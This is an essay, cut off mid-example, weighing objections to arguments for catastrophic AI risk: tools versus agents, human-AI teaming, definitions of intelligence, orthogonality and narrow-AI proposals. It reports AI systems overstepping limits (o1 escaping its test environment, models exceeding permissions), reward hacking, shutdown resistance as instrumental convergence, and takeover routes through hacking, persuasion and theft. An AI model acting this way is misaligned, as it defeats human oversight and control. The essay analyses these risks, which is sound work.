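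- **An agent's abilities are closer to hand.** Someone who multiplies quickly in their head will do it more often than someone who has to fetch a calculator.

She thinks the calculator kind of advantage matters most in brief, fast, unimportant tasks. Quick mental arithmetic helps people buy cheaper groceries, but anyone choosing a mortgage will take the trouble to find a calculator. She isn't sure how much the other two kinds matter. If they matter little, agents would be well ahead in fast-moving situations, while people with tools would still do most of the large one-off jobs, such as advanced science.

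In mathematics, people with narrow tools already seem unable to keep pace with general agents. A large team of agents produced OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, rather than a mathematician with a set of tools.

### Why tools might become agents

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the writer Gwern Branwen gives an economic reason and a technical reason why AI development is unlikely to stop at tools.

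Agents have an economic advantage over tools because people want results rather than advice. A driver would rather be driven than be told the best route. A person who has to approve every step also slows the process down, and the loss grows as the machine gets faster. Gwern's example is high-frequency trading, in which programs buy and sell shares in fractions of a second. A firm can't have people check many of these trades and stay profitable, even though going without checks can be ruinous. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost about $440 million in 45 minutes because of faulty software.

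But trading programs are narrow agents, and firms restrict what they can do. Their use is good evidence that competition removes people from fast decisions, but it doesn't suggest that competition replaces those people with general systems. A firm needs a general system only when the work between runs of its narrow tools keeps changing, as it does in research or management.

Gwern's technical reason is that acting helps a system learn. A program that has seen 99 photographs of dogs and one of a cat will learn faster if it can request more photographs of cats. AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves of human Go players, then improved from professional to superhuman strength by playing against itself. Gwern adds a short proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool. An agent can always limit itself to giving answers, so it matches the tool when acting doesn't help and can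 beat it when acting does.

The proof assumes the agent has learned when not to act, and it doesn't show how large the advantage is. The examples also use the word "agent" loosely. A system that picks its own practice games is making choices, but it doesn't need a goal in the outside world or permission to spend money. Developers could get much of this benefit and still release the finished system as a tool.

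*Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, disputes that people with narrow tools could reliably keep pace with a general agent. It argues that AIs become more driven as companies train them to be more effective, whether or not the engineers want that. One example is OpenAI's o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix a broken test. This would be an example of the first of Grace's advantages, though one incident can't show that capable tools are impossible to build.

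### Replies to Drexler

Richard Ngo wrote the most thorough reply, *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), after several conversations with Drexler. He agreed that AI services might well replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs before anyone built a single superhuman system. But he didn't think services would remain competitive with such a system.

Ngo's main reason is that many jobs don't split into parts. While writing his reply to Drexler, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, revise it as he went, and draw on everything else he knew. He couldn't see how one service could understand the ideas and pass that understanding to another that wrote the essay. A single AI may well have parts inside it, but Ngo expects training to find better ways of dividing the work than people could specify or even understand. And if many services need the same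 abilities, it is more efficient to build those abilities once.

Developments since 2019 have mostly supported Ngo on this. Companies trained large language models that can translate, summarise and program, rather than building a separate service for each task and connecting them. Specialised systems for language tasks are now usually versions of those models. Drexler was closer to the truth about how people use them, since most requests to a language model are still bounded jobs that end with an answer.

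Ngo also argues that whatever coordinates the services could be dangerous. A coordinator would need a broad understanding of the world to combine them for unfamiliar jobs, and it would have to work for long periods to carry out long plans. If it had goals of its own, it could use the services to pursue them. Drexler could also divide the coordinator into bounded services, but Ngo would then doubt that the result could compete.

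Ngo asks what purpose a chief executive serves once one AI gives strategic advice, and another carries it out, at least as well as the executive could. A company might remove the executive and tell the combined system to maximise shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats. Drexler's claim that general agents add no value is also more plausible for society as a whole than for a single owner, who would still want an agent told only to make money even if it produced nothing that AI services couldn't.

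### How much time does an agent save?

Gwern relies on *Amdahl's law*, a rule from computer engineering about the gain from speeding up one part of a process. If a person accounts for a share h of the total time, replacing the person with something instantaneous makes the process 1 ÷ (1 − h) times as fast. Removing human checks from a trade can double its speed if they take up half the time, but the gain is about 11% if they take up a tenth.

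An example with invented figures shows how much depends on what happens between the decisions. A job has two thinking steps, one before a tool runs and one after. Each takes a person 8 hours and an agent 1 minute:

| Between the two thinking steps | Person's total | Agent's total | How many times as fast the agent is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16 hours | 2 minutes | 480 |
| A one-hour tool run | 17 hours | 1 hour 2 minutes | 16 |
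| A one-day tool run | 40 hours | 24 hours 2 minutes | 1.7 |
| A 30-day experiment | 736 hours | 720 hours 2 minutes | 1.02 |

The agent thinks 480 times as fast in every row, but with the 30-day experiment it finishes only about 2% faster. It finishes at least twice as fast only if the wait is under about 16 hours, which is how much thinking time it saves. Its speed therefore matters most in mathematics, software and anything where an opponent is reacting, and least in work that depends on growing cells or building factories.

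An agent could still get ahead in slow work by choosing better experiments. If a person needed three 30-day experiments to learn what the agent learned from one, the agent would finish about three times as fast, almost entirely because of better judgement. It could also run more projects at once. In 30 days, a person working 8 hours a day could do the thinking for 15 of these projects, and the agent could do it for more than 20,000. No laboratory could carry out that many experiments, so the shortage would move from ideas to testing. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls checking AI-generated ideas the new bottleneck in science.

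The table's comparison is unfair to people in one respect, because it covers only people who think unaided. Suppose instead that a language model drafts each decision in a minute and the person spends half an hour checking it. With the one-hour tool run, the job now takes 2 hours 2 minutes, and the agent's speed advantage falls from 16 times to about 2. This calculation illustrates Grace's argument, which is a strong one. But the tool that saved the person 15 hours of thinking was a general system. A structure predictor or a chess engine couldn't have drafted the plan, so people with only narrow tools would still need the 17 hours shown in the table.

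### What do people add?

Half an hour of checking is worth the delay only if it improves the result. Chess players have tested this for longer than anyone else, through *advanced chess*, where each side is a person with a computer.

Gwern describes how the human's role shrank in chess played with computer help. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By the early 2000s, players relied mostly on the program but still won many games by choosing well among its suggestions, and they didn't have to be grandmasters to do so. In 2005, two amateurs with three computers won an online tournament against teams that included grandmasters. From about 2007, human mistakes decided more and more games, and some were as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. People now mostly prepare openings before the game.

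People working with chess engines beat engines alone, but only for about a decade. Chess is also an unusually bad case for people with narrow tools, because the engine's goal is fully specified and nobody needs to interpret it. A person working with a protein predictor has more to contribute, such as deciding which protein is worth studying.

A reviewer who improves one AI system's results can worsen those of a more accurate system. Suppose the reviewer corrects 60% of a system's errors but wrongly overrules 10% of its right answers. If the system is right in 700 cases out of 1,000, the reviewer fixes 180 errors and spoils 70 right answers, which raises the total to 810. If a better system is right in 900 cases, the same reviewer fixes 60 errors and spoils 90 right answers, which lowers the total to 870.

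*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI, but adding a person tended to make the results worse when the AI was better. Combinations did worse on tasks that involved making a decision than on tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or an image.

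Those experiments date from 2020 to 2023, and many gave people a single recommendation from a system that couldn't explain itself or answer follow-up questions. Working with a 2026 agent is more like managing a colleague. TechSpot's *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code* quotes Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, as saying that agents and engineers together finished a complex migration of code to a new system six times faster than engineers alone could have a year earlier. But this is a single project that Google chose to publicise, and the claim doesn't include a comparison with agents working alone, which is the comparison in which chess players did badly.

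### People and agents in AI research

Companies that build general agents also use them heavily, so their own research is a good place to see whether people still contribute. At Google DeepMind, AI accounted for 91.3% of code changes by September 2026, according to Huxiu's *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026). But only 11.9% of the requests to merge code into the company's software were fully autonomous. In the other 88%, people set the direction, corrected the AI over several rounds or rewrote important parts.

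"Fully autonomous" here means that a person gave fewer than three rounds of instructions. The 88% therefore includes changes for which a developer sent only three short messages, as well as changes for which a developer rewrote most of the code. It is a share of changes, not of hours worked. The figure is good evidence that DeepMind's engineers still direct most of the work, but weak evidence that they have to, because it doesn't show what would have gone wrong without them.

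DeepMind's safety report for its latest model, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), found no significant acceleration of AI research from end to end. Amdahl's law may explain how this could be true even when AI writes nearly all the code. If writing code took a fifth of the time in a research project, doing it instantly would make the project only 1.25 times as fast. The rest of the time goes on deciding what to try, waiting for models to train and interpreting the results.

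Anthropic seems to have gained more. METR spent 11 weeks there between August and October 2026 and estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). METR tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. The speedup estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers can't check much of the reasoning.

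None of this shows agents doing the research alone. Epoch AI has a test of whether AI can automate AI research, and the early answer in Owen (2026), *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, is no. Experts disagree about what comes next. *When AI Builds AI*, a report by Newman, Khan and colleagues on a July 2025 workshop, describes some observers who expect full automation and others who see a mundane extension of existing software tools.

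Koray Kavukcuoglu, who runs Google DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's progress. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) uses the term for AI systems that help scientists design, train and debug the next generation. This is close to what Drexler predicted, because the improvement is spread over a research process that people still direct, but general models do much of the work he expected specialised services to do.

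The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* reports that the AI-generated share of Google's new code rose from 25% in October 2024 to 50% a year later and then to 75%. Human developers review this code, but Pichai says the company is moving to "agentic workflows", in which AI systems work with increasing autonomy. Google's engineers are keeping pace with general agents by managing them, not by assembling better narrow tools. A sceptic can fairly take this as evidence that agents haven't left people behind, but it doesn't show that people will do without general agents, because the engineers who are keeping up depend on them.

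## Does the case for catastrophic risk need a definition of intelligence?

The objection concludes that arguments for catastrophic risk fail because they rely on a confused idea, a machine that is smarter than people at everything. This follows only if the arguments need that idea. People who make them often talk about intelligence, and not always in the same sense, but most of the argument can be made without the word. Its main weakness is then that nobody knows which abilities would let a machine overpower humanity.

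### The standard argument

Grace wrote a useful outline of the case for risk, though her purpose was to look for holes in it. In short, it has three steps:

1. Developers will build AI systems that are more capable than any person, and at least some of these systems will pursue goals.
2. Some of those goals will conflict badly with what people want.
3. Such systems will be able to take control from people, either suddenly or by gradually gaining money and influence.

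"Intelligence" usually appears in all three steps. It describes what developers will build, and it explains why people would lose. It enters the step about goals through what Bostrom calls the *orthogonality thesis*, the claim that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal (a goal pursued for its own sake). The computer scientist Stuart Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, gives the example of a driverless car. Making it a better driver won't make it refuse to go to addresses divisible by 17. If the thesis is true, we can't count on a clever enough machine to work out the right goals for itself.

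A further idea, *instrumental convergence*, explains why a harmless-sounding goal could lead to conflict. Some subgoals, such as staying switched on and getting more money or computing power, help with nearly any final goal. A machine whose goal is to fetch coffee can't do so if someone has switched it off, so it has a reason to prevent that, even if survival is not one of its final goals.

### What proponents mean by the word

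Bostrom defines superintelligence by its results across nearly all domains and takes no position on how such a machine would work. But when he introduced the orthogonality thesis in 2012, he used "intelligence" more narrowly, to mean roughly skill at finding the means to an end.

Yudkowsky's older definition is "efficient cross-domain optimization", which *Playing Taboo with Intelligence* explains by comparing animals with people. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but neither can do the other's job. A person can watch both and build a dam with a honeycomb structure. Yudkowsky measures intelligence as an agent's power to get what it wants in a wide range of environments, divided by the resources it uses. He divides by resources because a gift of ten billion dollars would make someone much better at achieving goals but no cleverer.

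Dividing a system's performance by the resources it uses is sensible for comparing minds, but less so for judging danger. A wasteful system that fills a data centre could do more harm than an efficient one on a laptop, even if the efficient one scores higher. Total performance therefore matters more for the argument about risk.

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares divide the work of intelligence into predicting the world and steering it. In *Humans risk becoming tools in the hands of AI systems*, Matthan (2025) illustrates prediction with our confidence that the sun will rise in the east, and steering with following directions from one place to another. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, on the book's website, describes an exact measure of prediction, the same logarithmic score used to calculate pretraining loss.

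Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of building their conclusion into their definition of intelligence. The accusation has some merit. If "more intelligent" means "better at steering the world", then a machine more intelligent than humanity will get its way by definition, and the argument's last step needs no evidence. But the first step, that developers will build such a machine, then needs much more evidence, because the machine would have to steer the world better than eight billion people with governments and armies do, not just beat professors at exams.

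Yudkowsky and Soares say they don't need a theory of intelligence. In *Isn’t ChatGPT already a general intelligence?* (2025), they claim only that AI will probably gain whatever lets humans, but not chimpanzees, build rockets and cities, that it will then surpass humans, and that powerful AIs will probably pursue goals of their own. Their "superhuman AI" can still lose to the best people at a few tasks. They add that a machine probably wouldn't need full superintelligence to cause human extinction.

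### The charge of equivocation

An argument equivocates when a word changes its meaning partway through, as "light" does in "Feathers are light, and nothing light is dark, so no feather is dark." Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the case for risk makes this mistake. They reduce the case to two premises: that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and that any level of intelligence can go with any goals.

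They think each premise is true in one sense of "intelligence" but doubtful in the other. *General* intelligence is the human kind, and superintelligence is more of it. *Instrumental* intelligence is only skill at reaching a given goal:

| Meaning of "intelligence" | Superintelligent AI would be out of control | Any level can go with any goal |
|---|---|---|
| General | True | Doubtful, because the machine could reconsider its goals |
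| Instrumental | Doubtful, because the machine might never look beyond its task | True |

If "intelligence" means general intelligence throughout the argument, a machine that exceeds people in virtually every domain should also exceed them at ethical reflection. A person brought up to care only about counting grains of sand could reflect on this goal and give it up, so the machine ought to be able to do the same.

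Now suppose "intelligence" means instrumental intelligence throughout the argument. Go programs are already superhuman at finding the means to win, but they aren't dangerous because they process only information about the game. To become dangerous, such a program would have to take account of things outside the game, such as its electricity supply or its opponent's weaknesses. Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who has to keep working out what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle in order to win the war. They argue that a machine able to look beyond its assigned task as a general does should also be able to evaluate whether its goal is worth pursuing.

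Müller and Cannon illustrate this with an imaginary Go program called AlphaGo+++. In stories about AI risk, the program can think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off", and even that killing all humans would improve its chances, but it never concludes that "Some things are more important than me winning at Go". They find it arbitrary to allow the first two thoughts and rule out the third.

They consider two ways to repair the argument. The first is to say that no goal is better than any other, so the machine has nothing to discover, but this view is controversial and would need a defence. The second is to say that the machine might see that its goal is bad and feel no motivation to change it. They accept that this may be possible, but they think it would need its own argument and would make the orthogonality thesis unnecessary to the case for risk. They conclude that nobody has yet given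 a sound argument for existential risk from superintelligent AI.

Müller and Cannon say that highly capable instrumental AI could still cause very serious damage, perhaps even a catastrophe, if people designed or used it badly. They deny only that this would be a case of general superintelligence escaping control.

### Replies to the charge

The mathematician Olle Häggström replied within months in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), arguing that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He grants that a superintelligent machine could reflect on its final goal, but says it would judge any alternative by that same goal. For example, a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips might consider protecting ecosystems instead. It could compare the two goals only by how many paperclips would result, so it would nearly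 always keep its original goal.

Häggström describes an exception in which a more powerful machine threatens to destroy every paperclip unless the paperclip machine adopts the goal of protecting ecosystems, and promises a heap of 100 quadrillion paperclips if it agrees. The paperclip machine rewrites its own goal because that produces more paperclips. Even when it takes this very wide view of its situation, it is reasoning about means and ends. So the line that Müller and Cannon call arbitrary has a simple basis, which is that AlphaGo+++ acts only on thoughts that help it win at Go.

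This reply assumes that "better" always means better by the standards of the machine's own goal. Häggström acknowledges that the reply would fail if three disputed philosophical views were all true: that objective moral truths exist, that any sufficiently intelligent being can discover them, and that whoever knows them must act on them. He is sceptical of the combination but thinks nobody can give it a probability of zero or one, so the possibility lowers the risk without removing it. Even if all three views were true, we might not be safe. Bostrom has discussed the possibility that the objectively right act would be to turn all matter, including human brains, into whatever produces the most pleasure.

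In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, the philosopher Leonard Dung cites a 2020 survey in which 65% of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards objective moral truths, and 41% towards a necessary link between moral judgement and motivation. If the two opinions were unrelated, about 27% would hold both. The true share is probably lower, because Dung expects people who believe in objective moral truths to be more likely to reject the link.

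Dung argues that even the strongest form of the link wouldn't protect anyone. Some people understand moral theory very well but don't care about it. Philosophers who believe in the link usually accept that such people exist, but deny that these people's statements about right and wrong are genuine moral judgements. They would say the same of a machine that wrote excellent ethics papers and then turned everyone into paperclips.

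Dung also cites evidence from AI research. Developers can use reinforcement learning to train a system to pursue almost any reward, including silly ones. One game-playing system learned to go round in circles collecting points instead of playing as its designers intended. Dung leaves open whether the same is true of a system that can handle a wide range of complex tasks in the real world, since learning to do so might restrict which goals it could have.

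The replies succeed on the point of logic, but they don't show that bad goals are likely. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticises the wider debate for moving from "a clever machine could have terrible goals" to "a clever machine probably will". How likely bad goals are depends on how companies train their systems. In OpenAI's test, GPT-5.6 Sol often exceeded its permissions and GPT-6 Astra never did, although they scored equally for ability, so training can evidently improve a model's behaviour.

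### Would a truly intelligent machine know better?

In a debate with Russell on the Munk Debates podcast, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued that a truly intelligent machine would understand what people mean when they give it incomplete instructions. She said that a machine that used up all the energy in the universe to carry out a simple task would lack common sense that even humans have, so nobody should call it superhuman. Russell replied that a powerful system could pursue harmful goals as easily as good ones, and that people find it very hard to write down everything they care about.

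Russell and Mitchell were partly using "intelligence" to mean two different things. Russell meant the power to bring about many kinds of outcome, while Mitchell meant something closer to being sensible and helpful. The machine that uses up the energy is just as dangerous if we don't call it intelligent. Mitchell's argument is stronger as a prediction that learning to understand people usually makes a system act on what they mean. If that's right, powerful machines will tend to be safer than Russell fears. But it's possible to understand what people intend without caring about it, as successful swindlers do.

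Russell gives a similar answer to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who thinks no program could be clever enough to subvert human society without understanding the problems it was causing. Russell replies that the program may understand these problems but have no reason to treat them as problems if its goal leaves out what people value.

In the same article, adapted from his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, Russell responds to Kelly's claim that "smarter than humans" is meaningless because intelligence has many dimensions. He says a machine could exceed people in every relevant dimension, but it wouldn't have to. Chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than humans, even for sequences of digits. By Kelly's reasoning, humans aren't smarter than chimpanzees, yet chimpanzees survive only because humans allow it. This is a good answer to Kelly because it shows that one group can dominate another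 without being better at everything, even if nobody has a scale for ranking them.

### The argument without the word

The three steps need only small changes if a list of abilities replaces "intelligence":

1. Developers will build systems that pursue goals and are better than people at hacking, persuasion, research, planning and acquiring resources.
2. Some of those goals will conflict badly with what people want.
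3. These abilities will be enough to take control from people.

Pachocki (2026) similarly argues in *An Alien Mind* that machine intelligence isn't directly comparable with human intelligence, and that AI doesn't have to match every human ability to be very useful or very dangerous: "it just needs to surpass enough of them". The philosopher Susan Schneider uses the term "savant systems" for AI far above people in some areas and far below them in others. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* repeats her warning that anyone who expects humanlike AI before superhuman AI could be caught off guard.

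Researchers can check the first step one ability at a time. Fortune (2026) reported some of OpenAI's figures on research. By mid-August, experiments per researcher had reached their highest level since the company began counting in January 2025. But when agents succeeded at jobs lasting four to eight hours, people had stepped in at least once in over half of the cases. The table combines this with evidence from Pachocki and from the projects in mathematics and protein design:

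| Ability | What it could give a system | Where things stood in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Access to other computers, data and money | Becoming superhuman, according to Pachocki |
| Persuasion | People who will do physical work for it | Pachocki expects some agents to bargain with, trick or blackmail people |
| Research | New technology, including better AI | Agents proved a famous theorem, but people still set OpenAI's research priorities |
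| Planning | Success at long projects | OpenAI's researchers hand over very little high-level planning |
| Acquiring resources | Computing power, equipment and staff | Claude could manage a budget, but people gave it the money and accounts |

The systems in the table outperform people at some tasks and depend on them for others. Pachocki's view of hacking deserves weight because he can see models that OpenAI hasn't released. He also has a commercial interest in how powerful they seem, although he called for slowing down in the same essay.

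The charge of equivocation no longer applies to the second step, because the ambiguous word is gone. Müller and Cannon's underlying question remains, but it is now an empirical one: does training a system in these abilities also give it acceptable goals? Pachocki describes a case involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which OpenAI's agents followed a rule against manipulating people but took other actions that went beyond their task and against the spirit of their training. He also warns that a model with good principles can learn to bend them if developers train it hard enough on very difficult objectives.

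The restated argument is therefore still logically valid, and none of its steps mentions intelligence. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* points out that an AI doing world-class science thousands of times faster than the best scientists would have an enormous effect on the world, even if people denied that it was truly intelligent.

### Safety rules that go ability by ability

AI companies already judge danger in this way. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling severe risks, had no threshold for overall intelligence in the version of April 2025. It set two levels for each of three abilities:

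| Ability | "High" | "Critical" |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives a novice real help in making a known threat | Helps an expert create a highly dangerous new one |
| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help |
| AI self-improvement | Is worth a good mid-career engineer to every OpenAI researcher | Fully automates AI research |

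A model can reach a level for one danger and not for the others, and each level calls for its own safeguards. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework have also set separate thresholds for separate dangers. A company can therefore add safeguards to a model that is good at biology without deciding whether it counts as AGI.

The companies haven't agreed on which abilities to track. OpenAI removed persuasion from its list in that version, while Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation a few months later. Many of the thresholds concern what a person could do with the model, rather than what the model might do by itself. A system could also stay just below every threshold and still be dangerous because it combined several abilities. Pachocki wants such policies to develop into widely mandated safety standards, with auditors, governments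 or international bodies to enforce them.

### Does ability bring power?

The restatement doesn't help with the third step, where Grace's objections are strongest. She argues that humans owe their success mainly to sharing and accumulating discoveries, and much less to individual intelligence. She imagines Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, and Bob, an average person in modern America. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean because generations of other people worked out how to make and deliver them.

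On this view, a machine somewhat cleverer than any person shouldn't be able to outdo a whole society. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of the mathematical genius John von Neumann.

Russell's comparison of humans with chimpanzees shows that a group can prevail without being better at everything. It is not evidence that one clever individual can prevail over a civilisation, because humans dominate chimpanzees with tools and institutions that no individual could have invented.

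Grace adds evidence that cognitive ability is a weak predictor of power:

- People with an IQ of 130 earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ.
- Elected politicians are only slightly cleverer than average.
- Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, isn't a major force in the world.
- Elephants don't rule gnats.

Grace uses chess to answer the objection that people are too similar for the effect to show. The best and worst players are about 2,000 rating points apart. That is comparable to the gap between an amateur and someone who moves at random, which she estimates at between 400 and 2,800 points.

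Her evidence counts against the idea that a small lead in intelligence brings control. It is weaker evidence about machines, because a clever person is limited to one body, one working day and one vote. The elephants are also an awkward example, since humans have come close to wiping them out in many places.

Grace also argues that much of a person's power comes from access to rights, wages, relationships and jobs. If AI systems can't own property and their earnings go to their owners, they may do brilliant work for decades without becoming powerful. She adds that most goals don't justify trying to seize control, because doing so would take enormous resources and probably fail. She says that taking over the universe would help her find romance, but it is nowhere near the best way to find it.

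### Copying, speed and coordination

The usual reply is that human success is collective, but AI can be collective too. Once a company has trained a model, it can run as many copies as its computers allow. About 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours on OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. That is about 880,000 hours in total, or 440 years of work for one person at 2,000 hours a year.

The Manhattan Project was much larger. If a hundred thousand people worked on it for three years, they put in 600 million hours. If an hour of an agent's time were worth an hour of a person's, 10,000 agents would need almost seven years to match that, and a million agents would need 25 days. But much of the project's labour went into building and running enormous factories, which copies of a language model can't do by thinking. Copying answers the objection about von Neumann better than the one about Alice, because Alice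 would still need someone to lay the pipes.

Grace concedes that systems trained on the internet also start with much of the knowledge that made Bob better off than Alice. Her best guess is that AI systems will be better than people at absorbing human knowledge and at coordinating, which may leave them in a stronger position than a comparison of individuals suggests.

Coordination is the least certain of these advantages. Copies of one model can exchange messages quickly and may have similar goals. But companies give them different jobs and instructions, and agents working against people would have to cooperate without anyone noticing. Claude's protein project needed thousands of words of human advice on tasks such as supervising sub-agents, so present systems aren't especially good at organising work.

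Grace also asks why the same argument doesn't prove that corporations will destroy the world, since they pursue goals and can do far more than any individual. One answer is that corporations consist of people, who can refuse orders, resign or talk to the police. A corporation also can't make a million copies of its best engineer. As companies replace employees with AI, both limits weaken.

### Which abilities are enough?

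Nobody has a tested answer, and much depends on whether one ability can replace another. Suppose a system needs money and could get it by hacking, persuading someone or earning it, with an independent 20% chance of success at each. If it needs only one of these to work, it succeeds 49% of the time. If it needs all three, it succeeds less than 1% of the time. The figures are invented, but people who worry most about the danger often seem to imagine many routes to power, while those who worry least seem to imagine a long plan that fails if any part of it does.

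A system could also get around limits on its access. If it had no legal right to own anything, it could steal, or find a person willing to act for it. Grace herself imagines AI systems so persuasive that there is a constant risk of people handing them power, even though almost everyone distrusts them.

Some abilities may also have a ceiling. Grace points out that no machine can beat a good player at noughts and crosses, and that AI probably can't predict the weather much further ahead than people can. If politics and war are as unpredictable as weather, extra planning ability will soon stop helping. Hacking probably has a higher ceiling, because an attacker only has to be better than the defender.

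Developers are unlikely to stop at systems slightly more capable than a person, so even if Grace is right about those, later ones may be strong enough to overpower society. But the required level will change as well. A system that could overpower the society of 2022 might fail against a society that had spent ten years securing its computers and learning to control AI. Pachocki considers the need for such defences the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly, though he says it mustn't become an excuse for recklessness.

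Those defences would rely on other AI systems to find flaws and watch for rogue agents. They would help only if the defending systems did their job when it meant acting against another AI, possibly a copy of themselves. That depends on the defenders' goals, which an intelligence test wouldn't reveal.

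## Would building only narrow systems prevent a catastrophe?

One way to avoid depending on AI defenders with uncertain goals is not to build powerful general agents. People who propose this accept much of the objection's second premise, since they think more limited tools can do nearly everything people want from AI. But they still consider the danger real, and they conclude that it is unnecessary and that governments should stop companies from creating it.

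### The case for tools

The physicist Anthony Aguirre calls for closing the "gates" to AGI and superintelligence in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He runs the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies. On the essay's website, he defines AGI as the combination of autonomy (acting independently), generality (a wide range of tasks) and intelligence (skill at those tasks).

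Aguirre worries least about systems with only one of these properties. His examples in the chapter *Engineering the future* are an auction-bidding bot (autonomous), a small language model (general) and AlphaGo (highly skilled). He thinks systems with two of the properties are more useful and need more careful management. He would ban only systems that are high in all three. His proposal therefore allows more than narrow systems. A company could still sell a highly skilled general program that only answers questions, or a general assistant of roughly human ability.

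To enforce this, Aguirre proposes worldwide caps on computing power, at 10^27 operations for training a model and 10^20 operations per second for running it. He also wants developers of any system that acts on its own to guarantee limits on what it can do. They would have to give a numerical probability of failure and justify it, as engineers already do for other dangerous machines. He hopes mathematical proofs about software will eventually provide some of these guarantees, for example that a person can always shut a system down.

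Aguirre argues that we would lose surprisingly little by building only narrow systems. The world already has nuclear physicists, so advancing nuclear physics requires better tools for them rather than an artificial physicist. He admits that cures for diseases would take longer and calls this "a real cost". But we could still build AGI later if someone finds a safe way, whereas we could not undo a fatal mistake.

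That argument depends on how likely the mistake is. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose, for illustration, that waiting delays some medical advances by ten years, and that those advances would prevent a tenth of these deaths. Then 60 million more people die if we wait, about 0.7% of the people alive today. If rushing adds more than 0.7 percentage points to the chance that everyone dies, waiting saves more lives on average, even before we count future generations. Someone who puts the added risk at one in a million should prefer to rush.

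Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT and the president of the Future of Life Institute, makes a similar case. At a technology conference in November 2024, he called AGI "unnecessary, undesirable and preventable", according to Nextgov's *'Team Human' vs. AI* (2024). His essay *The Hopium Wars* argues against racing to build AGI before China does. He expects AGI to arrive before anyone knows how to control it, so the winner would be the first to lose control. In a post reprinted by the Future of Life Institute, he predicted that China won't want an uncontrollable AGI either.

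Tegmark uses "tool AI" to mean AI that people can control, and he would make companies prove that they can control a system before releasing it, as aircraft and drug makers must prove that their products are safe. Tool AI can't escape control under this definition, because a system that did wouldn't count as tool AI. The difficulty is proving that a system qualifies. Nobody can yet do this for a large language model, so a strict regulator would have to reject many products already on sale.

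### What a narrow system can do for patients

A Swedish trial measured how much one narrow system helps in breast cancer screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, 2026) reports results for about 106,000 women. For half of them, two radiologists read each scan, as is usual. For the others, a program first rated the risk of cancer and marked suspicious areas. Two radiologists then read the riskiest scans, and one read the rest.

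Screening with the program detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and caused no more false alarms. In interim results, the program also cut radiologists' reading work by 44%. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common in the group with AI, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

The scan-reading program can't plan, write software or otherwise pursue a goal, and patients don't need it to. Narrow systems also tend to do well at reading scans, because the input is images and hospitals have large collections of them with known outcomes. People would lose more from a ban on general systems in programming and mathematics, where those systems now lead.

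Limiting AI would also mean giving up more now than when Aguirre wrote. He judged that tools were "probably manageable" as long as they stayed comparable in power to the best systems of early 2025. General agents have since proved a famous theorem and begun writing most of the code at some AI companies. A government that wanted to hold AI at the early 2025 level would now have to withdraw products that people rely on. Aguirre's cap on training wouldn't hold AI at that level by itself, since most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 were trained with less than a tenth of the computing power it allows.

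### An AI that explains but doesn't act

Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, wants to build AI that is general but not autonomous. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) describes a "Scientist AI" that would understand the world without having goals of its own. Bengio founded the nonprofit LawZero that year to develop the idea.

Scientist AI would have two main parts. One would produce theories that might explain the available data and give each theory a probability. The other would answer questions by combining the theories' predictions, weighted by those probabilities. Current language models learn partly by imitating people, who have goals, and partly by earning rewards. Scientist AI would instead treat a sentence on the internet as evidence and try to explain why someone wrote it. They may have written it because it is true or because they were selling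 something.

Bengio and colleagues suggest using it to speed up research and to check the actions of AI agents. Suppose an agent wants to change the settings of a power grid, and Scientist AI is considering two theories, with these invented figures:

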